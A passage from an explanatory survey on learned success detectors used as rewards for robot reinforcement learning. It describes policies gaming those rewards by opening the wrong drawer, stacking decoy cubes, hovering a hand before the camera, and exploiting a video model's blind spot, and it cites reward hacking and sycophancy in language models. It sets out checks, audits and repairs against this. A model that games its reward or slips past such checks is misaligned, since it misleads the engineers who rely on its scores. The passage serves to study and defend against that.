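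As with any success detector, a policy trained on the score can learn tricks that the recordings don't contain. Liang, Lin and colleagues conclude that none of the models they tested is ready to reward a policy at every step, although the strongest are good enough for selecting and filtering attempts. In grasping, a finger-gap reading after the lift is better evidence than the model's judgment of whether the hand is holding something. The vision-language model can then be used to check whether it is the object named in the instruction.

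## Testing a reward model before training, and repairing it

An engineer can test a reward model by having it score attempts by the policy that is about to be trained, instead of relying on a ranking from fixed recordings. Luo and colleagues developed this test in *CriticHack* after their drawer experiment produced both more successes and more wrong-object failures.

### The two tasks and the control

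In the drawer task, a simulated arm has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer starts partly open. If the robot fails the task and pulls the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out, the attempt counts as a wrong-object failure. The remaining failures form a third group, and in most of them the robot makes little progress.

In the stacking task, the robot has to place a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube, either blue or almost the same red, lies nearby. Stacking the decoy instead is a wrong-object failure. This task is closer to grasping because the robot has to pick up a cube. A cube counts as stacked only if it rests on the block without touching the gripper for the last three control steps.

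A program labeled every attempt using the simulator's record of joint positions and contacts. The reward models received only camera images and the instruction, so their mistakes couldn't affect the labels.

After learning only from demonstrations, the drawer policy opened the correct drawer in 17.2% of attempts and committed a wrong-object failure in 14.1%. Luo and colleagues then trained it by reinforcement learning for 40 rounds of 126 attempts, using Robometer's estimated probability of success as the reward. The control used the same starting policy, algorithm and number of attempts, but its reward was the ground truth from the simulator, measured as the distance the middle drawer had opened, divided by 54 mm and capped at 1. Any consistent difference between the resulting policies therefore comes from the reward.

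### More successes and more wrong drawers

The table shows changes in percentage points, measured on 512 test attempts per policy. The first and last rows average five training runs, and the other two average three.

| Training reward | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer, with its developers' training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
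| Ground truth | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The 1.6-point increase under the ground-truth reward is within the margin of error. Wrong-object failures rose by at least 9.2 points in each of the five Robometer runs and by at most 4.1 points in any of the five ground-truth runs. Three more runs with each reward gave similar results.

Even these figures leave out attempts in which the robot opened both drawers, because those count as successes. Across all attempts, the share in which the robot pulled the upper drawer out by more than 20 mm rose by 15.7 percentage points with Robometer and 5.0 with the ground truth.

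The recipe in the third row, by Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, gives the robot a small penalty at every step until the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. In a related set of drawer attempts, 89% of wrong-object failures crossed that threshold, compared with 73% of successes, so opening the wrong drawer was a more reliable way to stop the penalties than opening the right one.

Luo and colleagues also repeated the experiment with a different cabinet layout and a starting policy already trained on learned rewards. Success rose by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8 points. Each policy faced the same 512 starting conditions before and after training, so the researchers could track how the outcome of each attempt changed. Over five training runs, training mostly turned failures with little progress into successes (302 attempts) or wrong-object failures (189 attempts). Only 45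 successes became wrong-object failures, and 50 wrong-object failures became successes.

The effect also appeared on a real Franka Research 3 arm. The researchers ran the policies from the first layout on a matching cabinet without further training, with 120 trials in each row.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
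| Trained on ground truth | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The 14.2-point gap in wrong-object failures has a 95% interval of about 4 to 25 points, so its direction is clear, but its size is uncertain. The trials can't establish which reward gave the higher success rate. An engineer who looked only at the success column would see an improvement under Robometer and have no reason to suspect a problem.

### Why a good accuracy score hid the error

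A common measure of a success detector is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

On the original drawer policy's attempts, Robometer had an AUROC of 0.850, which suggests that it separates successes from failures well. But this figure is an average over different kinds of failure:

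$$A = \lambda A_W + (1-\lambda)A_N$$

Here $A_W$ is the AUROC for successes against wrong-object failures, $A_N$ is the AUROC for successes against all other failures, and $\lambda$ is the share of failures that involve the wrong object. There were 72 wrong-object failures among 424 failures, so $\lambda$ is 0.17. Robometer barely distinguished them from successes, with an $A_W$ of 0.539. The other failures must therefore have been much easier:

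$$A_N = \frac{0.850 - 0.17 \times 0.539}{0.83} \approx 0.91$$

The direct measurement in the paper is 0.914.

The same equation shows that the overall AUROC depends little on how Robometer scores wrong-object failures. If Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, $A_W$ would be zero and the overall AUROC would still be 0.76. If it had scored them all below every success, the overall AUROC would be 0.93. In the second cabinet layout, Robometer usually scored wrong-object failures above successes. Its $A_W$ was 0.372, and 13 of its 16 highest-scoring attempts were wrong-object failures, yet its overall AUROC was 0.813.

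To find the cause, Luo and colleagues scored the same videos again with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", all the scores fell to around 0.01, so the instruction does affect Robometer's output. With "open the top drawer", attempts that had opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, and those that had opened the top one averaged 0.60. The score reflected whether the robot had opened a drawer, but not whether it was the drawer named in the instruction. RoboReward had the same problem.

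Robometer's training included mismatched instructions, but Luo and colleagues recommend harder examples, in which the robot performs the requested action on the wrong object in the same scene. A video of someone picking up a cup does little to help a model distinguish between two drawers.

A good result on another benchmark would not have ruled out the problem either. In the benchmark by Liang, Lin and colleagues, Robometer rarely scored a failed attempt as high as a typical completed one, even though the failures included wrong objects and destinations. But on the drawer task, its average score was 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.64 for successes.

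### Which outcomes become more common

The exponential reweighting formula explains how training can increase both outcomes. It comes from maximizing the average reward minus the penalty for moving away from the starting policy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)}\right]$$

Here $\tau$ is an attempt, $\pi_0(\tau)$ is its probability under the starting policy, and $\pi(\tau)$ is its probability after training. The second average is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. At the best possible policy, shifting a little probability from one attempt to another can't improve the total. This requires $r(\tau) - \beta\log(\pi(\tau)/\pi_0(\tau))$ to have the same value for every attempt, which gives

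$$\pi(\tau) = \frac{\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. *GARDO* (2025), which applies the formula to image-generating models, takes the ratio for two competing samples. $Z$ then cancels, and the change in their relative probability depends only on the difference between their scores.

To find out what happens to a whole type of outcome, such as opening the wrong drawer, add up the probabilities of all attempts of that type. If $\beta$ is large, training pressure is weak and $e^{r/\beta}$ is approximately $1 + r/\beta$. The share of outcome $c$ then changes by a factor of

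$$\frac{p(c)}{p_0(c)} \approx 1 + \frac{\bar r_c - \bar r}{\beta},$$

where $\bar r_c$ is the mean reward for that outcome and $\bar r$ is the mean for all attempts. An outcome becomes more common if its mean reward is above the overall mean. It doesn't need to outscore the successes.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the same condition for language models that learn to agree with a user's false beliefs. Luo and colleagues applied it to robots and made most of their predictions before training.

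On the drawer task, the overall mean was 0.32. Successes averaged 0.64 and wrong-object failures 0.61, so the remaining failures averaged about 0.18. The rule therefore predicts that successes and wrong-object failures will both become more common, and the remaining failures less common.

The full formula can also predict how much they will increase. Luo and colleagues reweighted the starting policy's attempts and chose $\beta$ to match the rise in Robometer's score during training. This predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2. The measured increases over eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2. The prediction for wrong-object failures was too low, possibly because reweighting old attempts can't account for new behavior that arises during training.

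Under strong pressure, comparing mean scores can wrongly predict whether an outcome becomes more or less likely. Suppose that 90% of the attempts with some outcome score 0.2 and 10% score 1, for a mean of 0.28, while every other attempt scores 0.4. With $\beta = 1$, the odds of that outcome fall by about 8%. With $\beta = 0.1$, they rise about 40-fold, because the few attempts that score 1 now outweigh the rest. Shapira and colleagues point out that a few very high scores can reverse the direction of the change in this way.

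In a separate drawer experiment, Luo and colleagues kept the policy's network fixed and trained only a small selector, which chose among 24 fixed sequences of the random noise that the network turns into movements. In one run, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 and wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54, even though Robometer's average score rose from 0.30 to 0.79. The training had concentrated on the highest-scoring sequences, which mostly opened the wrong drawer.

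These selector experiments also allowed a comparison between the new rule and AUROC. In the five drawer runs that used Robometer, the gap between the mean for wrong-object failures and the overall mean correlated at 0.80 with the measured change in those failures. The AUROC for successes against wrong-object failures correlated at only 0.10. Neither correlation is precise with so few runs. Over a wider set of 26 results from both tasks, the full formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the measured changes in wrong-object failures.

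### The right comparison for stacking

Comparing an outcome with the overall mean makes sense if that outcome can replace any other kind of attempt. The stacking policy was more restricted because it chose a cube mainly by its position, so swapping the two cubes largely swapped which one it stacked. If training taught it to prefer one position, it would stack whichever cube was there. The relevant comparison was therefore between decoy stacks and target stacks.

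Robometer tended to give higher scores to stacks made with the cube from the second position. Before training, Luo and colleagues used this tendency to predict the results for three placements.

| Placement | Mean score, target stacks | Mean score, decoy stacks | Predicted increase in decoy stacks | Decoy stacks before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target first, near-red decoy second | 0.55 | 0.67 | Yes | 20% → 69% |
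| Target second, near-red decoy first | 0.73 | 0.52 | No | 18% → 0% |
| Target first, near-red or blue decoy second | 0.67 | about 0.45 | No | 18% → 0% |

All three predictions were right. In the first placement, training on the simulator's record of target stacks eliminated the decoy stacks, so Robometer caused the increase. In the other two placements, Robometer was a good reward, and success reached at least 84%. The first two placements use the same cubes and reward model and differ only in which cube is where.

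The third placement is a harder test of the explanation. After training, the policy stacked neither decoy, even though near-red decoys still scored higher than the targets they appeared with. Those scores alone would predict more decoy stacks. But the policy chose one position for both decoy colors, and stacks of the blue decoy averaged only 0.17, so the target's position earned more on average across the two colors.

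These results also show that the rule can mislead with the wrong comparison. In the second placement, decoy stacks scored 0.52 and the mean for all attempts was 0.34, so comparing the two would have raised a false alarm. An engineer has to know which outcomes compete, and may need an experiment such as swapping the cubes to find out.

There is evidence that in ordinary grasping, capable policies often try to grasp the wrong object, which training could then reinforce. In *InstructMove*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the general-purpose policy π0.5 in simulated scenes with one named object and five others. The policy reached the named object in 74 of 100 scenes and lifted it in 48. With a blank instruction, it still lifted something in 64. If a reward model scored any lift as progress, this policy could fail in the same way as the drawer robot. Neither study trained a policy on that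 task with a learned reward, so this remains a prediction.

### A check that needs no training

Luo and colleagues turn the rule into a check with four steps:

1. Run the starting policy once on the evaluation set.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the proposed reward model.
4. Reject the reward model if wrong-object failures have a higher mean score than the attempts they compete with.

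In their experiments, this took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. A simulator can label the attempts automatically. On a real robot, a person can label the videos, which is practical for a few hundred attempts, but having to do so throughout training would defeat the purpose of a learned reward.

The researchers applied the check in nine studies. Four used stacking (the three placements above and a test of a repaired reward), and five used the drawer task. The table's last column compares the increase in wrong-object failures with the increase under the ground-truth reward.

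| Reward on the drawer task | Mean, wrong-object failures | Mean, all attempts | Predicted increase | Extra wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | Yes | 9.2 points |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | Yes | 9.7 points |
| Robometer, developers' recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | Yes | 9.2 points |
| Robometer, second cabinet layout | 0.70 | 0.34 | Yes | 5.3 points |
| Repaired Robometer | 0.19 | 0.27 | No | 0.0 points |

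All nine predictions were correct, and all but two were made before training. Those two were for the drawer studies that used Robometer's success probability unchanged. The result is encouraging, but these are not nine independent tests, because they cover two tasks and all but one used some version of Robometer's output.

The size of the gap also doesn't reliably predict the damage. The gap was only 0.07 for the recipe and 0.29 for the plain Robometer reward, but both raised wrong-object failures by 9.2 points. The two rewards use different scales, so a small gap doesn't mean a reward is safe.

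Luo and colleagues also applied the check to videos of the starting policy on the real arm. Wrong-object failures averaged 0.59, compared with 0.10 across all 120 trials, so the check would have rejected Robometer there too. There were only about ten wrong-object failures, which is enough to be convincing with a gap this large, but a smaller gap would need more trials.

### Keeping the policy close to its start

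According to the formula, training more gently or raising the penalty $\beta$ after a reward model fails the check makes the change smaller, but under weak pressure it doesn't alter which outcomes become more common.

The drawer policies behaved this way. In the second cabinet layout, Luo and colleagues measured the policies' KL divergence from the starting policy at four points during training.

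| Training round | Distance from start, per decision | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 | +1.1 points | +0.7 points |
| 20 | 1.01 | +3.1 points | +2.0 points |
| 30 | 1.62 | +6.2 points | +2.7 points |
| 40 | 2.15 | +8.4 points | +3.8 points |

Stopping earlier would have reduced both the harm and the benefit. Distance also doesn't show which policy has learned the wrong behavior. In the first layout, the policies trained on Robometer and on the ground truth ended at nearly the same distance (2.46 and 2.33), but wrong-object failures had risen by 10.2 points with Robometer and 1.9 with the ground truth, averaged over eight runs each.

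Research on language models supports this interpretation. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that a KL penalty limits how much a model changes but not in which direction. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge" that leaves the faulty reward unrepaired.

The penalty can also prevent useful learning. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), a stronger penalty cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. The checker accepted some incorrect answers as well as correct ones, and the penalty kept the model close to its original mix of the two, which training would otherwise have improved.

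But limiting how far the policy can move from its start can help greatly if the reward model's errors lie far from that start. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a language model trained with a KL penalty won 40.2% of comparisons, and one trained without it won 7.2%. The second model had moved about 20 times as far from its start, to responses that the reward model could overrate because its training data included nothing like them.

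For a robot, a limit is therefore less useful when the starting policy already makes the mistake. The drawer policy opened the wrong drawer in one of seven attempts, so keeping the trained policy close to it couldn't rule out that error. A limit would be more useful against the strange arm movement that fooled the pushing classifier, because that movement may have been rare at the start.

### Putting the other objects back

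Luo and colleagues' repair removes the credit that a robot earns by moving an object the instruction doesn't name. After an attempt, the program restores the simulator state for each of the eight frames that Robometer will receive. It moves every unnamed object back to where it started, leaves the robot and the named objects alone, and renders the frame again. Robometer then scores the edited frames with the original instruction.

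If the robot opened the upper drawer, the edited video shows the arm moving while the drawer stays where it started. If it opened the middle drawer, the middle drawer is still open in the edited video. The method needs no outcome labels or further training of Robometer.

On the starting policy's attempts, this lowered the mean score for wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, while the mean for successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61. The mean for all attempts was 0.27, so the repaired reward passed the check. In the stacking placement where Robometer had failed, decoy stacks now scored 0.01 on average and target stacks 0.55.

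Training confirmed both predictions. On the drawer task, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, almost the same changes as with the ground-truth reward. In stacking, success rose from 19% to 82%, and none of the three final policies stacked the decoy in 128 test attempts. On the real arm, the drawer policies trained on the repaired reward had a success rate of 18.3%, compared with 17.5% for those trained on the original Robometer reward. Their rate of wrong-object failures was 10.8%, compared with 24.2%.

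Several simpler repairs failed:

- **Rendering the frames again without moving anything.** In stacking, the final policies stacked the decoy in 47 to 91 of 128 attempts. The improvement therefore came from putting the objects back, not from some difference in the new images.
- **Giving no reward if any unnamed object moved more than 1 mm.** Of the starting policy's 88 successes on the drawer task, 85 had nudged another drawer at least that far. Training on this rule cut successes from 88 to 25 out of 512.
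- **Subtracting the score for the wrong instruction.** The researchers scored each video for opening the middle drawer and subtracted its score for opening the top one. Because Robometer confused the two drawers, this ranked most wrong-object failures above successes.

The 1 mm rule failed because careful attempts often nudge other objects, as they do when grasping in clutter. Putting the objects back avoids the need to choose a tolerance, since a nudged drawer returns to its place and the robot keeps its reward for opening the right drawer.

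An alternative is to train a small success classifier on labeled attempts, as Luo and colleagues did for the second cabinet layout, using 384 attempts labeled by the simulator. The classifier gave wrong-object failures a mean score of 0.05, below the overall mean of 0.12. Training with the classifier as the reward raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures. Multiplying its output by Robometer's gave nearly the same result, so Robometer added no measurable benefit. This approach needs labels, and some of the labeled attempts came from policies already trained on learned rewards during development, which a team starting a new task wouldn't have.

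The re-rendering repair needs a simulator that can restore and edit a scene. It helped on the real robot only because the policies had trained in simulation first. Using it to train directly on hardware would require editing the camera images, which Luo and colleagues didn't test. In a crowded bin, a robot may properly move a box aside to reach a mug, and putting the box back could hide the mug or leave the box overlapping the hand.

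### Would the check have caught the hovering hand?

The 2017 failure, in which a robot hand hovered in front of the camera, didn't involve a wrong object, so the check would need a new category for it. Suppose a starting policy makes 512 attempts and the reward model can't distinguish hovering from grasping.

| Outcome | Attempts | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Real grasp | 20 | 0.90 |
| Hand hovering in front of the object | 12 | 0.90 |
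| Other miss | 480 | 0.05 |
| All attempts | 512 | 0.10 |

With hovering as a separate category, the reward model would fail the check, because 0.90 is far above 0.10. But if the engineer grouped all failures together, their mean would be 0.07, below the overall mean, and the reward model would pass. Watching the highest-scoring failures before choosing the categories would make this mistake less likely.

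The labels would also have to come from the simulator or another camera. Luo and colleagues suggest that people can label videos of a real robot, but the people in the 2017 experiment mistook hovering for grasping. If they had labeled videos from the same camera view for the check, they would have marked the hovering attempts as successes.

A starting policy might also hover too rarely for the check to detect it. If it hovers once in 500 attempts, a test of 512 attempts has about a 36% chance of containing no examples. A training run of 5,040 attempts would contain about ten even if the policy never improved, which might be enough for reinforcement learning to learn the behavior. An engineer who already suspects hovering can script some examples and score those instead. This would show whether the reward model favors hovering, but not how soon the policy would discover it.

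In the 2017 experiment, the reward model and the policy also learned at the same time, so the engineers would have had to repeat the check as both changed.

Putting unnamed objects back wouldn't have repaired the reward either, because the hand and the object would stay where they were and the edited image would still look like a grasp. But the experiment took place in a simulator, so a program could have rendered the same moment from the side to show the gap between the hand and the object.

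## Detecting gaming during training and auditing the finished policy

A reward model that passes a test before training can still fail later, because the policy may learn behavior that the test attempts didn't contain. In their survey, Wan and colleagues propose nine measures for reporting how far to trust a success detector. Six are for a detector that only sorts or ranks attempts: the number of independent attempts behind each figure, separate counts of false successes and false failures, the kind of attempts tested, agreement with people, calibration, and error on unfamiliar robots. The other three are for a detector whose score is used as a training reward: the share of the reward gain that independent judges confirm, the detector's error on early and late attempts, and the false successes that a deliberate search finds.

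### How much of the gain is real

To calculate the confirmed share, engineers score the first and last versions of the policy with the detector used in training. They then score the same two versions with a panel of detectors that played no part in training. Suppose the training score rises from 0.40 to 0.85 and the panel's score from 0.38 to 0.53:

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{panel}}}{\Delta_{\text{training}}} = \frac{0.53 - 0.38}{0.85 - 0.40} = \frac{0.15}{0.45} = \frac{1}{3}$$

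The panel's score rose by a third as much as the training score. A negative ratio would mean that the panel's score fell while the training score rose. Wan and colleagues advise reporting both gains along with the ratio, because the ratio becomes unstable when the training gain is small. If the training score rises by only 0.02, an error of 0.01 in the panel's gain changes the ratio by 0.5.

The panel helps only if its members make different mistakes from the training detector. Robometer and RoboReward both gave high scores to robots that opened the wrong drawer, so neither would have exposed the other's error. For grasping, the panel should include a physical measurement, such as the object's weight after a lift. It should also count each kind of failure separately. In the drawer experiment by Luo and colleagues, Robometer's average score rose by 0.137 and true success rose by 0.102, about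 three quarters as much, even though wrong-object failures also increased.

The best evidence on how the confirmed share changes during training comes from language models. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and science questions, with another model grading each answer against a list of criteria. Every 25 training steps, three stronger models checked the criteria that the grader had newly marked as satisfied. With a weak grader, the share of these criteria that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With a stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

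On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak grader did best at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The grader's score was still at or near its peak when training ended, so someone watching only that score would have had no reason to stop earlier.

A robotics team can run a similar check on each saved version of the policy by giving the panel the attempts that the training detector accepted and recording the fraction the panel rejects. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a comparable routine for language models, in which two graders score the current model every 20 training steps. If the team uses the panel to decide when to stop training, the final audit needs a different measurement, because the team will have chosen the policy partly for its panel score.

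### Comparing early and late errors

The detector's error can grow during training even if the detector never changes. To measure this, an independent sensor or human reviewers label attempts from the first and last versions of the policy in the same way. The numbers below are illustrative and assume the detector accepts every real grasp.

| In 1,000 attempts | First version | Last version |
|---|---|---|
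| Real grasps | 100 | 700 |
| Failures | 900 | 300 |
| Failures that the detector accepts | 18 | 60 |
| Share of failures accepted | 2% | 20% |
| Share of accepted attempts that are false | 15% | 8% |

In the last row, the policy's failures are now ten times as likely to fool the detector. An engineer who tracked only the share of accepted attempts that were false would miss this, because the policy also grasps more objects, which lowers that share.

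Changes in the policy's behavior also undo calibration. If a detector is calibrated, about 90% of the attempts it scores at 0.9 are real successes. Suppose that 90 real grasps and 10 hovering hands get that score before training, and 300 real grasps and 200 hovering hands get it afterward. The chance that an attempt scoring 0.9 is a real success has fallen to 60%, although the detector would still give each video the same score.

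The same problem affects conformal prediction, a method that uses attempts with known outcomes to set an error margin for later ones. Its guarantee requires the later attempts to come from the same distribution as the earlier ones, and training changes that distribution. Wan and colleagues note that filtering attempts by their scores changes it too. Continuous recalibration can bring the long-run error rate back to its target, but it doesn't guarantee the rate over any limited period.

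### Searching for false successes

An engineer can also look for the detector's mistakes before the policy learns to exploit them. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) did this for programs that check mathematics, code and tool calls. It generated wrong answers designed to pass and counted how many did. A faulty mathematics checker accepted 83% of them, often because the right number appeared somewhere before the wrong final answer. A strict version accepted none. These answers were built to exploit such faults, so the 83% doesn't predict how often an ordinary wrong answer would pass.

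For grasping, a program could vary the position of a simulated hand, keep only the cases where the simulator confirms that the hand isn't holding anything, and list those with the highest scores. A person would then check which ones the robot could reach. The report should also give the detector's error on ordinary attempts, for comparison. Wan and colleagues' tool for testing attacks on robot policies, Provael, includes this comparison. Its check for unsafe behavior went off in 2 of 50 attempts without an attack.

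According to the September 2026 survey, no one in robotics had yet run such a search against a learned detector, and how far a policy could exploit one was largely unstudied. The following month, Luo and colleagues measured that exploitation in their drawer and stacking experiments. Individual cases had appeared earlier, including the policy that was supposed to put a nut on a peg.

### Signs of gaming during a run

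In the experiment by Gumbsch and colleagues, that policy's reward rose while its true success stayed flat, which is the most direct sign of gaming. In a grasping run, the score would rise with no improvement in lift tests. This can also happen without gaming if the reward includes partial credit, because a robot may learn to reach the object long before it can lift it. Watching the highest-scoring attempts should show whether the robot is gaming the reward.

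A policy's attempts may also converge on a blind spot in the model that judges them. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *World-VLA-Loop*, trained a policy to push a cube into a dustpan inside a video model that both generated the camera images and predicted success. After the first round of training, the policy had started moving in front of the cube, a movement that the video model simulated poorly. Liu and colleagues don't say how often this happened. In 30 trials on the real robot, successes still rose from 8 to 12, so improvement on the real task doesn't rule out gaming.

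Good grasping policies also settle into a narrow range of poses, so convergence alone proves little. Checking what the poses have in common is more informative. In real grasps, the fingers should end up in a similar place relative to the object. If the hand ends up anywhere along the line between the camera and the object, as in the student project with the reaching arm, the policy is probably exploiting the camera's view.

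Very short contact with the object is another warning sign, although the closest documented case involves a legged robot with a scoop. *Scoop-and-Toss* (2025) trained the robot to scoop up an object and throw it into a container on its back. When the researchers removed a reward for keeping the object close, the robot once hit the object with the edge of the scoop and sent it flying, which they attributed to the remaining reward for height. A gripper trained on height could learn to flick objects in the same way, though this is an inference. Plotting how long the fingers touch the object in each accepted attempt would reveal this flicking.

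Requiring the robot to hold the object for a minimum time excludes most brief contact. *Deep Sensorimotor Control by Imitating Predictive Models of Human Motion* (2025) requires five seconds for a lift. For a task that involves moving a block, *Learning from Guided Play* (2023) requires one second of motion and limits the block's acceleration, so that shaking the block or repeatedly dropping it doesn't count.

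Success that disappears when the judge's camera moves would suggest that the policy is exploiting the viewpoint. This is also an inference, based on the 2017 hovering-hand case. The cleanest test is to record the same attempts with a second camera and compare the judgments from the two views, because moving the policy's own camera can also cause failures in a policy that really grasps the object.

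### Auditing the finished policy

An audit should begin with a random sample of accepted attempts that covers every object and starting position. Reviewers need video of each attempt through the lift and release, from a camera that the training detector didn't use. They shouldn't know the detector's score or which policy made the attempt. Two people should independently label some of the same attempts, because Wan and colleagues point out that studies rarely report how often human judges are wrong.

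The audit also needs a sensor that was not used in training or in choosing the final policy. A wrist-force reading taken while the arm is stationary would work for objects heavy enough to register. Joint data may be less reliable, since Bedi's detector caught far fewer false successes in peg insertion than in cube transfer.

The team should then repeat the test with new objects and new camera positions, comparing the detector's results with the independent measurement each time. If both success rates fall, the policy hasn't generalized. If only the detector's success rate falls, the detector is probably rejecting real grasps. The most worrying result is a high success rate from the detector when the independent measurement shows few real grasps.

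Reviewers have to check rejected attempts as well as accepted ones. The audit by Kalashnikov and colleagues covered only the rejected ones. Suppose a policy makes 1,000 attempts and the detector accepts 800. Reviewers examine 100 of the accepted attempts and find 6 false successes, then examine 50 of the rejected ones and find 5 real grasps. Scaling up gives these estimates:

| | Real grasps | Failures |
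|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the detector | 752 | 48 |
| Rejected by the detector | 20 | 180 |

The true success rate is about 77%, close to the detector's estimate of 80%. But the detector accepted 48 of 228 failures (21%), so while it can roughly estimate this policy's success rate, it would be a risky reward for further training.

### How many attempts to review

A small number of trials leaves wide uncertainty about the failure rate. The drawer policies that Luo and colleagues trained on the ground truth had 12 wrong-object failures in 120 trials on the real robot (10%). The formula used to rank grip points in the Mercedes-Benz system gives the upper end of the 95% interval, about 17%. Changing the plus sign before the square-root term to a minus gives the lower end, about 6%. Halving the interval's width would take about four times as many trials. The formula also assumes independent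 trials, but these came from three training runs with 40 trials each, so the uncertainty about a newly trained policy could be larger.

Showing that false successes are rare takes even more work. As when testing a classifier on failures, an auditor must review about 300 randomly chosen accepted attempts and find no false successes to show with 95% confidence that their share is below 1%. If 1% of accepted attempts are false successes, the chance that $n$ random reviews find none is $0.99^n$, which falls below 5% at 299 reviews. If the auditor finds even one, the same conclusion requires considerably more reviews.

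| Share to rule out | Reviews needed if none are false | Reviews needed if one is false |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

A good system can easily fail the strictest test. If its true share of false successes is 0.5%, the chance that all 299 reviews are clean is only 22%. The team should therefore choose the sample size and the number of allowed errors in advance. Reviewing until the figures look acceptable would invalidate the table, although some statistical methods allow stopping at any time.

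These figures also assume that reviewers catch every false success. If they catch half, 299 clean reviews show only that the share of false successes is below about 2%.

### A defense inside the learning algorithm

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) presents MCVL, a method intended to prevent a policy from learning a trick. MCVL works with algorithms that store past experience as transitions and learn from them repeatedly. Each transition records a situation, an action, the reward and the next situation.

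MCVL starts with a set of transitions that contain no gaming. It uses them to train a reward model $R_\psi$, which predicts the reward for an action, and a value function $Q_\theta$, which predicts the total reward that will follow. When a new transition earns a reward close to the prediction, MCVL stores it. When the reward is surprising, the program makes two copies of the learner and trains one with the new transition and the other without it. It then runs both resulting policies for $n$ steps and scores each with

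$$\hat G = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t R_\psi(s_t, a_t) + \gamma^n Q_\theta(s_n, a_n).$$

The program stores the transition only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other copy. Otherwise it discards the transition and restarts the attempt. This tests whether learning from the surprising reward would make the policy worse by the standards it had already learned.

Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL on four small grid-based games and three simulated control tasks, none of which involved grasping. The closest was Reacher, in which an arm moves its tip to a target. The researchers added a hidden bonus of 50 points for keeping the tip in one small region for 15 consecutive steps. The ordinary algorithm consistently found the bonus when a target lay in that region, while MCVL filtered out those transitions. Across all seven tasks, MCVL's true performance was comparable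 to that of a policy trained on the correct reward.

Much of this benefit may come from the clean starting data. A simpler method trained the reward model on that data, froze it, and used its predictions as the reward without checking individual transitions. It matched the policy trained on the correct reward in five of the seven tasks. It failed badly in one of the other two, where MCVL still worked, so checking transitions can matter when the first reward model contains errors. MCVL took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long to train as the ordinary algorithm on the three control tasks.

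The researchers compared MCVL with a penalty that keeps the policy close to the starting policy. In the game Rocks and Diamonds, they found no penalty strength in any of the ten runs that would favor the correct policy over both the starting policy and the one that exploited the reward.

MCVL would be difficult to apply to a hovering hand. The most similar test was a game in which stepping on a bucket made every tomato plant look watered. MCVL avoided the trick only because the researchers gave it a model of the plants' true state. An engineer with the equivalent information about a grasp could often use it to correct the reward directly. The starting data could also be a problem, because a randomly moving hand might sometimes stop in front of the object, whereas random movements rarely triggered the bonuses in the control tasks. If the first reward model learns to give hovering a high reward,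 the check won't reject it.

With this method, if the estimated return of each policy is within $\epsilon$ of its true return, accepting a transition can make the forecast policy at most $2\epsilon$ worse than leaving it out would. This guarantee covers only one decision at a time, so it doesn't rule out a gradual decline over many decisions.

### Repairing a contaminated dataset

Attempts scored before the detector was repaired keep their old rewards. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms continue to train on stored attempts, so a hover stored with a reward of 1 still reinforces hovering. The team should stop training and rescore every stored attempt with the repaired detector, including the rejected ones. Wan and colleagues describe PEBBLE, a method that rescores stored attempts automatically whenever its reward model changes. Rescoring requires the original images and sensor readings,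 so they are worth keeping.

Confirmed false successes must be removed from data that a policy will imitate, because the policy would copy them, but they are valuable examples of failure for training a success detector. When Liu and colleagues included near-successes in their video model's training data, the generated outcome matched the real one in 90% to 92% of tests, compared with only 54% to 66% when they left them out.

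For reinforcement learning, the attempt can stay in the dataset with its correct reward. An extra penalty may not help. In MCVL, penalizing suspicious transitions worked less well than discarding them, because the penalties kept the trial copies from learning the trick, which made it harder to detect.

An independent check can reduce the number of attempts that people need to review in a large dataset. Suppose 800 of 10,000 accepted attempts are false, and the check flags 90% of those along with 2% of the real grasps. Reviewers then have 904 attempts to examine, and can restore the 184 real grasps among them. The 80 false successes that remain make up less than 1% of the data, but both detectors missed them, and they may all show the same trick. Reviewers should therefore take a random sample of the unflagged attempts and also search them for anything that resembles the known false successes.

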